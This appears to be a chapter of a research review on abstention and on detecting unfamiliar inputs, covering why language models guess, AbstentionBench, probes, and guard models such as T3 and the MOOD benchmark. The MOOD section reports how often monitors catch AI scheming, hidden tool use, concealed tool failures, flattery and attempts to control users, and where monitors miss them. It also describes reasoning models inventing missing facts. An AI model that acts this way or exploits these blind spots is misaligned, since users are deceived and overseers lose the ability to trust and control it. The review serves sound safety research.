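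A designer can also train a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not.

Finally, the designer can train the model itself to say "I don't know". *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) uses reinforcement learning with a reward for abstaining and states the size of that reward in the prompt. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a model with a 30% chance of being right should answer when the reward for abstaining is 0.2 and abstain when it is 0.8.

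### Why models guess

Unlike the cat-dog classifier, a language model can always write "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that it rarely does because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. In Chow's rule, this scoring makes the penalty for a rejection equal to the penalty for a mistake, so the threshold falls to zero and the model should never abstain.

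Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that abstains on the remaining 40 questions scores 60, while the model that guesses scores about 70 and ranks higher, despite giving about 30 wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues think a few extra tests for false statements cannot outweigh this incentive to guess, and they want the main benchmarks to stop penalising abstention.

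They also explain why a model produces false statements even before post-training. Consider the task of sorting statements into valid and invalid ones, where half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can do this by accepting every statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, they prove that

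share of errors in generated text ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − V/E − δ.

The term δ measures a kind of miscalibration that is expected to be small after pretraining. A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", so V/E, the ratio of valid responses to errors, is about 0.5%. If the model misclassifies 10% of the statements and δ is negligible, at least 19.5% of the statements it generates will be false.

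Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only one at a time. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before post-training. Detecting unusual prompts would not help, because the question is of a familiar kind and the model lacks only the answer.

### Which unanswerable questions models miss

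*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models abstain when they should, using 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions in total. It groups the questions that call for abstention into six scenarios. The examples in the table are invented.

| Scenario | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
| False premise | When did Australia join the European Union? |
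| Stale information | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | Is jazz better than opera? |
| Underspecified context | A baker sells some of her 40 loaves. How many are left? |
| Underspecified intent | When is the election? |

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. All date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer models may behave differently. The main measure was recall, or how often a model abstained when it should have. Another language model judged the responses and agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

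Abstention recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Models did much worse on subjective questions and questions with missing details or false premises than on questions with unknown answers. Model size hardly mattered, as the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters abstained about as well on average as the one with 8 billion.

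Kirichenko and colleagues found that training for reasoning made abstention worse. Two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention also fell in mathematics and science, the subjects on which reasoning training concentrates. For some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything before a problem's final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing facts. Letting s1.1 reason for longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but generally left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The intermediate steps often included expressions of doubt, even when the final answer did not.

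Tülu 3's developers released a version of the model after each stage of post-training, which gives some idea of the cause. Early stages improved abstention in most scenarios but reduced it for underspecified contexts, perhaps because the training data contained few such questions, as Kirichenko and colleagues suggest. A later stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. Adding a system prompt (standing instructions to the model) that described when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it fixes the underlying weakness. Such a prompt in effect describes the outliers to the model in advance.

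*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for a problem that has an answer but is too hard for the model. A model that sensibly abstains on a very difficult calculation would therefore lose marks. Artificial questions may still be informative, since *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on invented concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones.

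### Does learned abstention carry over to other questions?

If a model learned a general habit of abstaining when unsure, its designer would not have to anticipate each kind of unanswerable question. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier evidence that training on example instructions does not reliably produce abstention that generalises across domains. Later experiments, mostly on small models, have had mixed results.

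*When Silence Is Golden* (2026) trained models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters to abstain on questions about time, then tested them on other subjects. After supervised training on the easier time questions, both models correctly abstained more often on the new subjects. After training on the harder ones, only the larger model improved. Reinforcement learning made the models overconfident. The paper concludes that abstention is difficult to generalise.

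*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It used reinforcement learning to teach a 3-billion-parameter model to abstain and explain what was missing, and reports that the behaviour extended beyond the training domains. The gains were largest in mathematics, which overlapped most with the training reward, and the model still rarely abstained on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Reinforcement learning can therefore either strengthen or weaken abstention on new subjects.

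Some of the loss may come from the threshold rather than the score. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) trained a probe on a 7-billion-parameter model to choose an answer or abstain. On the kinds of question used in training, it scored between 0.87 and 0.88. A probe trained on MuSiQue, which has questions that require several facts, scored 0.682 on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. The model itself, without training in abstention, scored 0.702 when the prompt offered abstaining as a third option. Differences in difficulty between the datasets may account for part of the drop.

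The abstention score of a probe trained on a third dataset still had an AUROC of 0.93 on HellaSwag. The paper attributes the loss to the answers and the decision rule. Thresholds also transferred poorly in Shafaei and colleagues' image tests. If the ranking transfers, a designer needs only enough examples of the new questions to reset the threshold, far fewer than retraining the score would require.

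### Harm classifiers on unfamiliar prompts

Many developers also run a guard model, a classifier that reads prompts or responses and flags harmful ones. Activation probes are an alternative that needs less computation. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained small probes on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B and reached F1 scores (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 99%, 83% and 84% on three collections of prompts. They found the probes competitive with guard models more than 1,000 times as large.

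High scores can be misleading if the test prompts resemble the training prompts. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes to separate harmful prompts from Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same collections. They were then tested on HarmBench, which contains only harmful prompts, and Dolly, which contains only harmless ones. The table gives results for the largest model in each of three families.

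| Model | Harmful training prompts | HarmBench prompts flagged | Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 16.5% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | BeaverTailsEval | 21.0% | 12.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | ForbiddenQuestions | 2.5% | 5.2% |

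In five of the six rows, the probe flagged a larger share of harmless prompts than of harmful ones. A badly placed threshold could not cause this if the probe still ranked harmful prompts as more suspicious.

Wang and colleagues show that probes trained to detect harmful prompts had mainly learned how those prompts are phrased. They replaced the harmful content but kept the wording, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original collections correctly accepted only 8% to 37% of these harmless prompts. When the researchers rephrased the harmless versions for two of the collections, accuracy rose to 83% to 100%. The probes also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of harmless prompts such as "How to kill a Python process". A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on familiar collections.

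This may also explain the row with no detections. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca and HarmBench contain mostly instructions. A probe could therefore separate the training prompts by grammar and then accept every harmful instruction.

Results are better when prompts on a new topic come from a familiar collection. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed four randomly chosen risk topics from the training data of a prompt classifier. On three of the four, the classifier did about as well as a version trained on every topic. The test prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so their style would have been similar. The classifier may have learned something general about harm, but this test cannot rule out that it learned how harmful requests are phrased in this collection.

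*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) proposes leaving out whole datasets. Of the 18 datasets it combines, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a classifier could label prompts from those 11 correctly by recognising which dataset they came from.

A guard model might also have to report that a harmful prompt fits none of its categories, so that someone can add a new one. *ProGuard* (2025) tested this by removing half of the categories from several lists of risks and asking models whether unsafe content belonged to one of the rest. Most models did poorly, but ProGuard-7B, which was trained specifically for this task, did considerably better.

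### Learning only what ordinary prompts look like

An anomaly detector does not need a list of harms. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) trained a detector, T3, on about 40,000 prompts they considered safe. T3 uses three existing models to turn each prompt into vectors. It draws a ball around each safe prompt, just large enough to contain a fixed number of that prompt's nearest safe neighbours. It then records whether a new prompt falls inside any ball and how many balls contain it. This resembles Garov and Chaudhuri's learner, except that T3 derives its acceptance distance from the data.

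Two other features measure how many safe prompts fall inside a ball drawn around the new prompt, using its nearest neighbours among the other test prompts. T3 then fits a model to all these features on safe data and flags prompts with unusual combinations of values.

The table compares two versions of T3 with DuoGuard and PolyGuard, small guard models trained to recognise harmful content. The figures are AUROCs.

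| Harmful test set | DuoGuard | PolyGuard | T3, Gaussian mixture | T3, one-class SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.827 | 0.783 | 0.989 | 0.994 |
| AdvBench | 0.824 | 0.867 | 0.968 | 0.958 |
| HarmBench | 0.801 | 0.860 | 0.758 | 0.810 |
| BeaverTails | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.728 | 0.608 |
| XSTest | 0.842 | 0.801 | 0.679 | 0.580 |

T3 did best on OffensEval. At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive texts, the one-class version wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for DuoGuard. But OffensEval consists of social media posts, while the safe prompts came from collections of instructions and conversations, so T3 could have separated them by style alone. The test also does not measure how many harmless posts T3 would reject. The comparison favours T3 because the guard models classify texts by their content.

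Both guard models did better than T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest, where the prompts look more like ordinary questions. T3's safe training data also included conversations from HH-RLHF, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly safe examples in that collection contain a lot of toxic material. When they tried to separate the preferred responses in HH-RLHF from the rejected ones, no method did much better than chance. T3 did well on harmful requests disguised as a student's questions, with an AUROC of 0.98, so it can detect harmful prompts that don't look strange to a person.

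T3's performance depends partly on having many prompts at once. In four tests, it had to flag 21% to 35% of safe prompts to catch 95% of harmful ones when it used only the two features that compare a prompt with the safe training data. With all four features, it flagged less than 2%. A batch of test prompts from one harmful collection is easier to recognise than a single prompt, as with Rabanser and colleagues' batches of images.

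### Adding an anomaly detector to a guard model

Guard models and anomaly detectors make different mistakes, so a designer might combine them. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this combination with a benchmark called MOOD. They trained their own guard models because a commercial one may already have been trained on any harm chosen as a test. They used a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations and checked that seven kinds of failure were missing from it. Those failures could still occur in the pretraining text, but the researchers argue that a guard model learns which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training.

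They added two anomaly scores. One was the Mahalanobis distance of a conversation's activations from those of safe training conversations. The other was perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations predicts the words badly. They chose the weight of these scores using only familiar conversations. The table gives the share of unsafe conversations each detector caught at a threshold that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The guard models were based on Gemma 2 9B.

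| Unsafe conversations | Guard model | With Mahalanobis | With both scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Deception about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
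| Attempts to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

The paper's averages, 38.8% for the guard model and 45.7% with both scores, include familiar kinds of failure. For the seven new kinds alone, the averages are 31.3% and 39.2%. The anomaly scores help with failures nobody described to the detector, but the detector still misses most of them. On insecure code, even the best result is barely above the 1% that random flagging would catch. The jailbreaks are fixed examples, and an attacker who could test prompts against the detector might evade it more often.

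Perplexity worked well for flattery, where many words were unusual. It failed when the assistant hid a tool error, because a few surprising words had little effect on the average over a long conversation. An ensemble of five guard models did not help, because its members gave nearly the same outputs. Larger models did better, and a combined detector based on Qwen2.5 1.5B matched or beat a guard model about 20 times as large.

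Feng and colleagues also asked whether more varied training data would make anomaly detection unnecessary. For each kind of failure, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other six kinds added to its training data, and counted the failures that at least one of them caught. They then trained a single model on all six kinds. If the single model learned something general from the variety itself, it should catch clearly more failures than the six models combined. It did for hidden tool use and scheming, but the results were similar for most kinds.

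The anomaly scores also flag harmless conversations that look unfamiliar. When the researchers translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard model flagged none of them on its own but 98.4% with the Mahalanobis score added. Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 detects harmful prompts about equally well in 14 languages, but they don't describe matching sets of harmless prompts, so T3 might have the same problem.

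Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis score reduced false alarms on Swahili to 7.6%, and the detector caught as many unsafe conversations as before. A developer can therefore correct this kind of error with a few examples, but only after noticing that the detector rejects Swahili and checking that the conversations are harmless.
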